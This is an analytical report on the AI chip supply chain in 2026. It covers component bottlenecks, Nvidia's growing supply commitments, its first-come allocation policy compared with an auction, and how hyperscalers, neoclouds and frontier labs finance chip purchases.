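A company that wants more AI chips next year can rarely get them just by offering more money, because designers have to reserve components and factory time long before delivery. Each chip needs a processor, memory, packaging and a substrate, which is a small, dense circuit board beneath the package. Extra supplies of one do not make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest sets the limit:

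chips = the smallest of (working processors, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packages, substrates)

Suppose a designer has enough processors, packaging and substrates for ten million chips that need eight memory stacks each, but has only 64 million stacks. It can build only eight million chips, and buying more wafers won't raise that number.

In August 2026, Nvidia said that customers' forecasts implied its revenue would double in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028), but that it had enough supply to grow by only about 70 per cent (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). On those figures, it could fill about 85 per cent of demand. In November it raised its growth forecast to roughly 75 per cent (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026). If demand stayed the same, three months of work with suppliers had closed about a sixth of the gap. These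 figures measure the chip shortage only roughly, because planned price rises account for some of the growth, and customers who expect a shortage may ask for more than they need.

### The four bottlenecks

When an analyst asked Huang, then chief executive, to rank the constraints, he replied that "our entire supply chain is challenged". But the four main components differ a good deal in how many companies make them and how quickly those companies can expand.

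TSMC makes nearly all the leading-edge wafers used for AI chips. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication at 92 per cent, but this figure comes from a 2021 study and may not reflect the factory that TSMC has since opened in Arizona. TSMC began building that factory in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. Adding machines to an existing building is quicker, but AI chips then compete for space with processors for phones and computers.

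SK Hynix is the largest of the three HBM suppliers, with about 57 per cent of the market. Akimitsu gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, of 4,174, which implies that Samsung and Micron divide the rest almost evenly (57² + 21.5² + 21.5² ≈ 4,174). New memory factories take years to reach large-scale production. SK Hynix announced one at Cheongju, South Korea, in April 2024 and planned to finish the building in November 2025, with large-scale production to follow. Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, and CIO Dive identifies memory as the main reason.

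Packaging is even more concentrated. TSMC does about 90 per cent of it, for an HHI of 8,100, although that share depends on which processes one counts as competitors to CoWoS, TSMC's own process. The main alternatives are two packaging specialists, Amkor and Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), and Nvidia said in November 2026 that it was expanding capacity with both. Packaging uses less advanced equipment than wafer fabrication, so companies can add capacity sooner. The extra supply that Nvidia arranged in October, which includes packaging, is due between 2027 and 2028 (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*).

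Substrates come from a wider group of companies, including Ibiden in Japan, Unimicron and Kinsus in Taiwan, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea. But high-end substrates all need an insulating film called ABF, and one Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes nearly all of it. A substrate maker can expand its capacity in about two years, but only if it can get enough film.

It might seem odd for a designer to worry about a part as cheap as a substrate. Akimitsu's framework explains why. For small changes, and with everything else held constant, an input affects a product's cost according to this rule:

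percentage change in product cost = input's share of cost × percentage change in input price

Chip designers reserve memory to limit both cost and shortages, but they reserve cheaper parts almost entirely to avoid shortages. If memory makes up 40 per cent of a chip's cost and the substrate makes up 2 per cent, a 10 per cent rise in the price of memory adds 4 per cent to the total, while the same rise for the substrate adds only 0.2 per cent. However, a designer without substrates cannot finish any chips.

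### What a supply commitment binds a company to

A supply commitment is a designer's promise to buy components or pay for factory capacity. The designer forecasts how many chips it will sell and agrees on quantities with each supplier, which can then order machines and materials. In its quarterly report for October 2025, quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*, Nvidia attributes its commitments to the "long lead and cycle times" of its current and future products. These commitments include manufacturing orders and longer-term agreements for supply and capacity.

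Nvidia's commitments to suppliers now extend further into the future. In October 2025 it expected to pay almost everything it had promised within about 15 months. By July 2026 the payments stretched over several years, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. Of the $279 billion total, $92 billion was due by the end of January 2027, $87 billion in the following fiscal year, $88 billion in the year after that and $12 billion later. The $92 billion due in the first six months was large even for Nvidia, which spent $24 billion producing the goods it sold in the quarter to July. It was probably paying for some parts and capacity well before it could sell the chips that would use them.

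If demand falls, the designer bears most of the loss for as long as the contract lasts. This happened to Nvidia with the H20, a chip it designed for China to comply with US export limits. When the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had unsold stock and still had to buy more components. It took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter and recovered only $180 million of it in the next.

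The H20 was one product for one country, but a general fall in demand for AI chips would be much harder to absorb, because Nvidia couldn't use the surplus parts in other chips that were selling well. Its commitments to suppliers in July were about five times its $56.6 billion of cash and marketable securities, so it was relying on future sales to meet them.

Suppliers carry other risks. Most of Nvidia's payments fall due within two and a half years, but a memory factory can run for far longer, so its owner has to find buyers afterwards. The supplier also loses money if its customer cannot pay. Long contracts reduce but do not eliminate the risk of building a factory, which may be why memory makers have not built enough capacity to meet every demand forecast.

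### How Nvidia's commitments grew in 2026

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 (copy of its results on Boardroom Alpha) to $95.2 billion three months later (Nvidia, *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*). They reached $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July. The latest figure is $390 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The last column below divides each total by Nvidia's cost of revenue, roughly what it spent that quarter on making the goods it sold.

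| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Equivalent in quarters of production costs |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | 3.3 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | not calculated |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | 13.4 |

In August, Nvidia reported that its supply commitments had jumped to $279 billion, an increase it said was mainly for memory. A report from South Korea's Yonhap news agency attributes most of the total to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*).

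The $390 billion figure comes from press reports, but it is consistent with Nvidia's earlier accounts. In August the company listed $422 billion of total commitments, including cloud services, data-centre leases and investments but excluding its guarantees to customers. Adding the $111 billion rise in supply commitments gives $533 billion, close to the $540 billion total that Shilov reports for November. The $390 billion covers goods that Nvidia has promised to buy over several years, including wafers, packaging and other parts as well as memory, so Scott (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, is misleading in calling it a "memory stockpile". Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory in July.

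Nvidia's commitments rose nearly eightfold in dollars over the year, but the number of components on order has probably grown much less. The contracts now cover a longer period, and memory has become far more expensive. The table still shows that Nvidia has reserved supplies much further ahead. In October 2025 its commitments would have covered less than a year of production at the current rate, and a year later more than three years. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, said in November that the supply agreements extend to the end of the decade, Kerravala reported.

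### Capacity built for one customer

Under a dedicated-capacity agreement, a supplier sets aside production lines for one chip designer, and may build them specially, whereas an ordinary order gives the designer only some of a factory's output. Nvidia announced such an agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, on 17 November 2026. Kinsus plans to increase the capacity dedicated to Nvidia at its Taoyuan campus by more than 3.5 times. It expects to begin production in the second half of 2027 and to have all the additional capacity in place in the third quarter of 2028.

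Kinsus's expansion will take 19 to 22 months from announcement to full capacity, at a site it already has. It will be finished in 2028, the year Nvidia plans to introduce Feynman, the generation after Vera Rubin. Nvidia and Kinsus are therefore preparing to make parts for chips before anyone can see how well those chips sell.

The agreement is one of several. According to Uko, Nvidia made deals in October worth billions of dollars with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical components. The November announcement also included more substrates from Samsung Electro-Mechanics. Such deals help explain why Nvidia can plan a new chip generation every year, but they also leave it with more fixed obligations if a design is late or sells badly.

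The effect on other designers depends largely on whether the new lines use resources that were already serving those designers. If Kinsus adds machines and workers and can obtain more ABF film, its other customers may lose nothing, but if film remains scarce, new lines for Nvidia could leave less of it for everyone else.

### Memory prices

HBM consists of stacked ordinary memory chips, called DRAM. A factory that makes more HBM has less room to make DRAM for phones and computers, so orders from AI chip designers affect buyers outside the AI industry. The research firm Gartner forecast that DRAM prices would rise by 125 per cent in 2026, CIO Dive reported in August. Scott argues that Nvidia's contracts will reduce profit margins through 2027 at Apple, which also buys large amounts of memory.

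HBM contracts can't be the whole explanation, because Gartner expected an even larger rise, of 243 per cent, for NAND flash, which is used for storage and is not part of HBM. But AI data centres also need storage, and Kress told investors that the AI buildout was causing much of the memory shortage.

Nvidia's long-term contracts seem to guarantee quantities better than prices. In August, after more than doubling its commitments in a quarter, it said memory costs had risen more than it expected and would rise further in 2027. It forecast that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would fall from 75 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent in the quarter ending January 2027. At 71.5 per cent, production costs would be $28.50 per $100 of sales, up 14 per cent from $25.

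Nvidia planned to pass part of this cost on to customers by raising prices from the start of its next fiscal year, and expected its margin to recover slightly, to between 72 and 73 per cent. Some buyers had already received notice of AI server price increases of more than 15 per cent, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*. Costs had hardly begun to reduce Nvidia's margin by October, when it reported a quarterly margin of 74.8 per cent, above its forecast of 74 per cent.

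Higher memory prices hurt every chip designer, but a company that keeps almost three-quarters of its revenue after production costs can absorb them more easily than one with thin margins. It can also afford to outbid others for scarce supplies.

### Effects on rival designers

Economists call it foreclosure when a company controls an input that its rivals need and denies them access. Akimitsu describes this as how a concentrated supplier gains power over the companies that depend on it. Nvidia doesn't own TSMC or the memory makers, so it cannot order them to refuse other customers. But a large enough set of purchase contracts could have a similar effect by leaving too little supply for anyone else.

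Whether the contracts take supply from rivals or increase the total supply depends largely on when the goods arrive. Suppliers can do little to increase their output of wafers or memory over the next year, so anything extra that Nvidia reserves for that period is unavailable to other buyers. Over two or three years, a firm promise to buy can persuade a supplier to build a new production line. About 64 per cent of Nvidia's commitments in July were due by January 2028. Some of those payments may be advances for capacity that opens later, but the figure suggests that Nvidia was using much of the money to compete for supplies that already existed or were already planned.

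The later commitments are easier to defend. Memory makers that expect a slump after the boom have reason to build cautiously, and a customer willing to share the risk should lead them to build more. Kinsus' expansion is the best example, since it adds production lines that will not exist until 2027. Suppliers might have built some of this capacity anyway, because prices are high and many customers want it. They also have a reason to keep serving Nvidia's rivals, because a supplier with only one large customer has little bargaining power when the contract ends. This may be why Nvidia cannot get all the supply it wants, though suppliers may simply be unable to make more.

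Rivals' reservations are harder to see. Google and Amazon work with outside chip companies, so part of what they have reserved may appear in those companies' accounts, mixed with other products. Output gives some indication. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by roughly 65 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, while Nvidia's revenue grew by 20 per cent in its nearest comparable quarter. Comparing one quarter of unit sales with revenue is crude, but Broadcom could not have delivered so many chips without reserving wafers, memory and packaging months earlier. Nvidia's contracts had clearly not prevented Google from securing supplies by then, although most of the commitments were too recent to have had their full effect.

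Google and Amazon can also guarantee demand, since they install their chips in their own data centres and have the money to sign long contracts. AMD is more exposed because it needs memory from the same three suppliers and packaging largely from TSMC, and must also persuade outside customers to buy its chips. Firm orders from those customers would help AMD commit to its suppliers, which is one reason designers want buyers to commit early.

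New designers have the most difficulty because suppliers have little reason to reserve scarce capacity for a company with no record of sales. OpenAI addressed this by developing its chip with Broadcom, which already buys from TSMC on a large scale. Designers can also avoid the scarcest component. Groq, a start-up that formed a partnership with Nvidia in 2025, built chips that keep data in memory on the processor itself and need no HBM. Each chip holds far less data, so running a large model takes many more of them.

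## How pre-orders and allocation decide who gets chips

Nvidia secures components by committing to its suppliers early, and its customers secure chips in much the same way. The company says it fills orders in the sequence it receives them, at the price it quoted, and never sells to the highest bidder. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described this policy in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Jensen Huang*. Most order and delivery dates are secret, so outsiders can check his account only indirectly.

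### From forecast to delivery

A customer first gives Nvidia a forecast of how many chips it expects to need and when, which helps Nvidia decide how much to order from its own suppliers. Customers do this early because chips and data centres both take a long time to build. But a forecast doesn't reserve any chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the customer has to place a purchase order to do that.

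The purchase order puts the customer in a queue, which Nvidia serves "first in, first out". Nvidia says that when it began shipping its Vera Rubin generation in August 2026, it already had orders from every major hyperscaler, AI cloud and server maker. A company that placed its first order that month would have been behind all of them.

Nvidia also considers whether the customer can use the chips yet. If the customer's data centre is unfinished or other components are missing, Nvidia may supply someone else first. Suppose two customers have each ordered 10,000 chips, and Nvidia will have 10,000 ready in March and another 10,000 in June. The customer who ordered first won't have power in its building until June. If Nvidia filled the orders in sequence, the March chips would sit in a warehouse for three months while the second customer waited with a working site. Swapping the deliveries gets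 the second customer its chips three months earlier without delaying when the first can start using its own.

The exception makes sense, but it gives Nvidia some discretion to judge which sites are ready. Huang did not explain how Nvidia does this or whether a customer it passes over keeps its place. A customer whose building is slightly late might lose a few weeks or several months, depending on the answer.

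Large orders arrive in instalments over several quarters and then take time to install. Kerravala reported that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. By mid-November the new systems were shipping to Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer's summary of a company filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

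### How large the shortage is

The estimate that about 15 per cent of next year's demand will go unmet rests on an ambiguous phrase from Nvidia's August earnings call. Kress, the finance chief, said that customers' forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling next year". Analysts on the call took this to mean 100 per cent revenue growth, and Huang did not correct them. He said demand was "much higher" than the 70 per cent growth that supply allowed. On the analysts' reading, the shortfall equals 30 per cent of the current fiscal year's sales.

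Nvidia's sales for the current fiscal year should come to at least $415 billion, including the $130 billion it forecasts for the final quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Thirty per cent of that total is about $125 billion, more than the company sold in the three months to October.

The gap between supply and demand may have narrowed since August. Nvidia's newer forecast of 75 per cent growth starts from a larger base, because revenue in the October quarter alone beat the company's forecast by nearly $8 billion. If customers still want the same dollar amount as in August, about 11 per cent of demand would go unmet, but they may well want more by now. Kress said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). The August forecasts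 are still the latest figures for customer demand.

Customers may also have exaggerated their needs, though this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. A buyer that needs 100 chips and expects to get only 85 per cent of what it requests can ask for 118. If every customer did this, forecasts would overstate real demand by 18 per cent, enough to account for the gap. But Nvidia says customers are fully using its chips in every cloud it serves, and Google's willingness to pay SpaceX a large premium for rented chips suggests that the need is real. A first-come queue also gives buyers less reason to inflate their requests, because ordering sooner helps them more than asking for extra, though it may lead them to order before they are sure what they need.

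A queue puts the whole shortage on the customers who order last. Suppose customers order 100 units and Nvidia can supply 85. If early customers ordered 70, they get all 70, and late customers get the remaining 15, half of the 30 they ordered. If Nvidia instead cut every order by the same proportion, each customer would get 85 per cent of what it ordered.

### A queue and an auction compared

Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips to sell at a quoted price of $40,000 each. In January a cloud company orders 90,000. It values 60,000 of them at $70,000 each because customers are already waiting for them, and the other 30,000, which are for expansion, at $45,000 each. In June a start-up orders 30,000 chips, which it values at $60,000 each. The two orders exceed Nvidia's supply by 20,000 chips.

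Under the queue, the cloud company gets all 90,000 of its chips. The start-up gets 10,000 and has to wait for the rest.

Now suppose Nvidia holds an auction instead. Each buyer bids what a chip is worth to it, and all the winners pay the highest losing bid. The cloud company's 60,000 high bids win, and so do all the start-up's. The last 10,000 chips go to the cloud company for expansion. Its remaining bids lose, which sets the price at $45,000. In the table, a buyer's gain is what its chips are worth to it minus what it pays.

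| | Queue ($40,000 per chip) | Auction ($45,000 per chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's chips | 90,000 | 70,000 |
| Cloud company's gain | $1.95 billion | $1.50 billion |
| Start-up's chips | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Start-up's gain | $0.20 billion | $0.45 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue | $4.0 billion | $4.5 billion |

The start-up does better in the auction even though it pays more per chip, and Nvidia takes in an extra $500 million. The cloud company loses $450 million. Together, the three gain $300 million, because 20,000 chips go to a buyer that values each of them $15,000 more.

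An auction would not always help the smaller buyer. If the start-up valued its chips at only $42,000 each, it would get the same 10,000 chips as in the queue and pay $2,000 more for each. Auctions favour whoever can pay the most, and in this market that is often a hyperscaler or a very well-funded lab.

Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang why Nvidia didn't simply sell to the highest bidder. Huang called it "a bad business practice" and said he wanted customers to be able to depend on a quoted price. This concern is reasonable when customers must commit to land and buildings years before the chips arrive. He said Nvidia has likewise worked with TSMC for nearly 30 years without a legal contract, and that each side sometimes gets the worse deal. Charging less than the highest bidder would pay may also discourage the largest customers from moving more of their work to chips they design themselves.

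When Nvidia charges less than an auction would bring, the buyers who get the chips gain the difference. Cloud companies can raise their rental prices, as they did in early 2026. A company that bought chips early at the quoted price could charge its customers the higher rate, so a place near the front of the queue is worth money.

Nvidia's prices do change, though. Huang said in April that other chip companies charge more when demand rises, "but we just don't". Four months later Nvidia announced the increases that will pass on part of its higher memory costs. Both statements can be true if Nvidia honours existing quotes and charges more for new orders. But demand for AI chips is a large part of why memory is scarce, so strong demand does raise Nvidia's prices indirectly.

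New products give Nvidia another chance to reset its prices. The company says its potential revenue per gigawatt of data-centre capacity has grown from about $18 billion with the Hopper generation to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Much of that increase pays for faster chips and additional equipment, so it is a poor measure of price alone. But because a new generation arrives every year, a quote for one product does not protect a customer from new prices for long.

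### Why large buyers get ahead

Huang said that a customer could order a single rack or $100 billion of equipment, and that either would be "no problem". If allocation works as he described, a large order has no formal priority over a small one. Large buyers do well because they can more easily order early and have a site ready.

In August 2026 Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud division would deploy another 2 million GPUs from that quarter through the one ending in July 2028. Spread evenly over the eight quarters, that is 250,000 chips a quarter, more than the 196,000 that Omdia estimated Amazon bought from Nvidia in all of 2024. Nvidia did not give a price or say how many of the chips were already under firm purchase orders. To the extent that they were, a company that orders in 2027 will compete for the supply left after Amazon's deliveries.

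Few companies could make such a plan. Amazon can be fairly confident that it will use chips arriving in two years, because it has many cloud customers as well as its own products. A start-up may not know whether it will still be in business by then. If it orders too many chips, it may be unable to pay for them, but if it waits until it is sure of its needs, it joins the back of the queue. Public bodies also tend to order late, mainly because of their budgeting and procurement rules.

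Sites are just as important. Huang told investors in August that a customer often has to secure land, power and a building shell two or three years ahead. For a planned campus at Portsmouth, Nvidia expects about 1.5 million GPUs to use 4.25 gigawatts. At that rate, Amazon's 2 million GPUs would need nearly six gigawatts, far more than most companies could find. A hyperscaler also builds in many places at once, so it may be able to send chips to another building if one is late. A company whose only site is late would have to let the next customer go first.

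Nvidia has also given some customers with strong credit ratings longer to pay for large purchases that it will ship over several quarters, which raised its average collection time to 60 days. Kress said frontier labs have plenty of demand for their products but are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit profiles can support. They may be unable to finance an order early enough even when they know they need the chips.

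Smaller buyers are still getting chips despite these advantages. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's sales to data-centre customers other than hyperscalers were $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. These sales had nearly tripled in a year, while Nvidia's total data-centre revenue had slightly more than doubled. Nvidia expects neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. But part of this growth serves the largest companies, because hyperscalers rent neocloud capacity when they cannot build fast enough.

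In the latest quarter, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers rose 23 per cent from the previous quarter, to $60.1 billion, while sales to its other customers rose 19 per cent. Nvidia had expected the other customers to provide most of the growth. Hyperscale sales may have risen faster partly because hyperscalers installed Vera Rubin quickly, since a customer that can put chips to work in a month is ready for the next delivery sooner.

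### How Google and Amazon allocate their own chips

Google and Amazon install most of the chips they design in their own data centres, so outsiders usually cannot queue to buy them. Managers at each company divide the capacity among its products, its AI lab and its cloud customers. Suppose Google has 100,000 new TPUs, and both Google DeepMind and an outside lab want them. The outside lab would pay rent immediately, while DeepMind might use the chips to build a better model for Google's own products. Google can choose the use it values more, regardless of who asked first.

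The two companies have revealed little about how they make these choices. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but that share is the combined result of many decisions and doesn't show how Google makes them.

Investment has also affected who gets chips. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Google and Amazon invested heavily in Anthropic when it was young, and that Anthropic used their compute in return. He said that venture capital firms would never have put $5 billion to $10 billion into an AI lab, so labs needed the money from their suppliers. Such a deal gives a chip designer like Amazon a large customer for a new chip before many others have learned to use it. It also gives the customer a claim on capacity that a company without a similar deal would find hard to match.

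Huang, who competes with both companies, also said in the interview that all the growth in TPUs and Trainium came from Anthropic. This is probably an exaggeration, especially for TPUs. Anthropic's order from Broadcom is only a small part of TPU production in 2026. Anthropic also rents TPUs from Google, but DeepMind and Google's own products use many too. The claim is closer to the truth for Trainium, because Anthropic may already have been using more than half of Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025.

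A lab that buys TPUs outright, as Anthropic has begun to do, depends less on Google's internal priorities. But Google and Broadcom still decide how much of the output to sell, and Google wants many of the same chips for itself. Nvidia has no cloud business of its own, so it calls itself a "neutral partner" to neoclouds.

### Reports of favouritism and retaliation

The best-known story of special treatment comes from Oracle's Larry Ellison, who joked to financial analysts in September 2024 that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for GPUs at a dinner. Huang later told Dwarkesh Patel that the dinner happened but that "at no time did they beg for GPUs", and that they only had to place an order. The story does not show that either company moved up the queue, but it does suggest that two very large buyers thought it worthwhile to press their case with Huang in person.

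A more serious claim is that Nvidia steers scarce chips towards neoclouds to depend less on hyperscalers that are designing rival products. Dwarkesh Patel put this to Huang, naming CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda as beneficiaries. Huang rejected the premise and said Nvidia goes out of its way not to pick winners. Yet he had just said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's help, and that Nscale and Nebius would not be where they are today. When Patel asked how he reconciled the two statements, Huang replied that these companies had come to Nvidia with a business plan and had sometimes needed investment to get started.

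Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, also thinks that Nvidia is shaping the market. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he explains why Huang is, in the introduction's words, "bankrolling neoclouds to engineer a multipolar world". His account and Huang's denial could both be true, because Patel is describing Nvidia's funding and Huang was describing its queue. A neocloud that receives an investment can place its purchase order and prepare its site sooner, and so reach the front of the queue without Nvidia breaking any rule.

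Nvidia also helps some customers meet its readiness test. Through a partnership with SoftBank Energy, it has secured the land, power and building for the Portsmouth campus, which will host only Nvidia's chips and provide capacity for OpenAI. Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs by August 2026, so it has a financial interest in some of the companies waiting for its products. Customers without such support have to find the money and the site themselves, though this doesn't prove that Nvidia delivers to the companies it supports out of turn.

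The evidence of retaliation is weaker. In February 2024 Jonathan Ross, the founder of Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* that potential customers were afraid Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to Groq. Groq was then selling a rival chip, so Ross had a commercial interest in the claim, and he did not name any customers. That September, Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether Nvidia penalised buyers that did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia responded that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whichever product suits them best.

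Huang's denials are not strong evidence either, since he has an interest in presenting the company as fair. The blogger thezvi calls him an "unreliable narrator" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, a commentary on the April interview. Huang's account has at least been consistent. On an earnings call in February 2024, he also said that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly, and asked why it would send them to a data centre that was not ready.

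Nvidia's treatment of its biggest customers is evidence against a general policy of retaliation. Google and Amazon design the most successful alternatives to its chips, yet Google was among the first to receive Vera Rubin, and Amazon has its plan for 2 million GPUs. OpenAI is developing its own chip and still has Nvidia's financial support. But these customers are so large that punishing them would cost Nvidia a lot. A small cloud company that wanted to try AMD's chips would have far less protection, and it might stay with Nvidia out of fear even if Nvidia had never delayed anyone's order. To find out whether Nvidia has delayed orders in retaliation, an investigator would need to compare order dates, site readiness and delivery dates for customers that did and did not buy rival chips.

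## How chip purchases are paid for

Huang told investors in August 2026 that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $60 billion, twice as much as five years earlier. About $40 billion of that can go to Nvidia for chips, networking and related equipment, according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The buyer has to find most of the money before the site earns anything. Hyperscalers use their own earnings and borrow on the whole company's credit. Neoclouds borrow against their chips and customer contracts. Frontier labs rely on investors, on landlords who build sites for them and, increasingly, on Nvidia.

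### What hyperscalers spend

The five largest hyperscalers will spend nearly $800 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of more than 60 per cent, according to forecasts that Kress quoted on the August call. Kress didn't say who made the forecasts, and Nvidia benefits if investors believe them.

Much of this money pays for things other than Nvidia's products, such as custom chips, buildings and power equipment. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers in the three months to October were $60.1 billion, about 30 per cent of what those companies would spend in an average quarter of 2026. The true share is probably lower, because their spending has been rising through the year.

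Even a very profitable company may have to borrow to buy chips at this pace, because it pays for them long before their full cost appears in its profits. If it buys $100 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, its reported profit falls by $20 billion a year, but it pays the whole $100 billion at the start. A lender can make such a loan because it has a claim on the whole company's income. Google could repay a loan out of advertising revenue even if the chips it bought stood idle.

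Kress said that hyperscalers' revenue growth was accelerating, and that cloud companies had more than $2 trillion of signed contracts still to fulfil. But some of those contracts are with frontier labs, which have yet to raise or earn much of the money. Dan Ives, an analyst who is enthusiastic about Nvidia, still said that the "yields/debt issue is not going away" (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Some of the spending goes through separate companies whose debts do not appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets, as with Meta's Hyperion data centre.

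### How a neocloud borrows

A neocloud has no advertising business to fund its chip purchases, so it pays a small part of the cost itself, borrows the rest against the chips, and repays the loan with the income from renting them out. This collateral loses value quickly because Nvidia releases a faster generation every year.

Suppose a neocloud borrows $800 million for four years at 10 per cent interest. It has to pay about $250 million a year, and after two years it still owes nearly $440 million. If its main customer leaves then and the used chips would sell for only $300 million, the lenders cannot recover the full debt by seizing and selling the chips.

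Kress said lenders typically want a customer to commit to the whole site for many years before they will fund it. Few customers are large and reliable enough to do this, and most of them are hyperscalers. This helps explain why CoreWeave depends so heavily on one customer. A neocloud that served hundreds of start-ups on short contracts might earn more per chip, but it would have trouble getting a loan.

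### Nvidia's revenue guarantee

Nvidia now offers neoclouds a way around this problem. It signs a take-or-pay contract for part of a site's capacity, agreeing to pay for it whether or not anyone uses it. This guarantees the neocloud a minimum revenue. The neocloud takes the contract to lenders, who assess the project themselves and provide the money. The neocloud spends much of the loan on Nvidia's chips and rents them out. If revenue exceeds the guaranteed minimum, Nvidia gets a share of the excess.

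"We get paid twice," Kress said, once for the hardware and again from the rent. She also stressed that Nvidia was not making loans. That is correct, but it takes on a risk that the lenders would otherwise have refused or charged more for.

Kress gave no percentages, so the terms in this example are invented. A site costs $900 million, including $600 million for Nvidia hardware, and the neocloud takes out the $800 million loan described above. Each year, loan payments and $50 million of running costs come to $300 million, and the neocloud expects to earn $500 million in rent. Nvidia guarantees $240 million a year on 60 per cent of the capacity, and takes a quarter of anything that capacity earns above $240 million.

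| Change in rents | Site's rental income | Nvidia receives or pays | Neocloud's surplus or shortfall | Neocloud's result without the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | $500 million | receives $15 million | $185 million surplus | $200 million surplus |
| 30% lower | $350 million | pays $30 million | $80 million surplus | $50 million surplus |
| 60% lower | $200 million | pays $120 million | $20 million surplus | $100 million shortfall |
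| 80% lower | $100 million | pays $180 million | $20 million shortfall | $200 million shortfall |

The neocloud loses first. If rents fall by 30 per cent, its surplus drops by $105 million, while Nvidia pays only $30 million. If rents fall by 60 per cent, the neocloud can still repay its loan, but only with Nvidia's money. The lenders are at risk only if rents fall further, because the neocloud may then default even with the guarantee. If it does, they lose whatever they cannot recover by selling the chips.

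Nvidia could end up worse off than if it had never sold the hardware. It made $450 million on the original sale, at a gross margin of 75 per cent, but would pay out $480 million if rents stayed 60 per cent below expectations for all four years.

Nvidia's risk depends on why rents have fallen. If the cause is one badly run neocloud, Nvidia can look for someone else to use the capacity it has to pay for. But if rents fall everywhere because there are too many chips, Nvidia has to pay on many guarantees at once, just as customers are ordering fewer new chips.

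### Money for the frontier labs

Venture capital firms put over $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, according to Kress, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025. She said roughly 70 per cent of such funding goes on compute, which would be about $280 billion for those six months. These figures include many companies much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Nvidia's own investments in frontier labs had reached nearly $50 billion by August, which Kress called a small fraction of the spare cash the company expected to generate over the same period. Nvidia can afford these investments, since it reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter to October alone. Huang said his only regret was not investing more, and sooner.

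Nvidia is also setting up financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to pay for the labs' data centres. It expects the platforms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. At $60 billion per gigawatt, $500 billion would pay for a little over eight gigawatts, but that sum is a target. The investors would bear most of the risk unless Nvidia guaranteed their returns.

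A lab can avoid paying for construction by renting the building from a developer. But the developer needs loans too, and its lenders want assurance that the tenant will still be paying rent in 15 or 20 years. OpenAI and Anthropic can't give that assurance on their own because, as Kress put it, they lack "investment-grade financing capacity", the kind of credit record that lenders consider safe.

### The Ohio campus

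Nvidia's largest guarantee supports the campus near Portsmouth, Ohio, which SB Energy is building for OpenAI. Nvidia (2026) announced in August that SB Energy will own and operate the site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The plan is for eight gigawatts of computing load, and Nvidia is supporting the first 4.25. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

Nvidia was reportedly first discussing a $250 billion guarantee and a further $350 billion of chip financing in July (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). It eventually cut the guarantee to $120 billion, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026), or just under that amount, according to Patrizio (2026), *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. The limit in Nvidia's own accounts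 is $105 billion.

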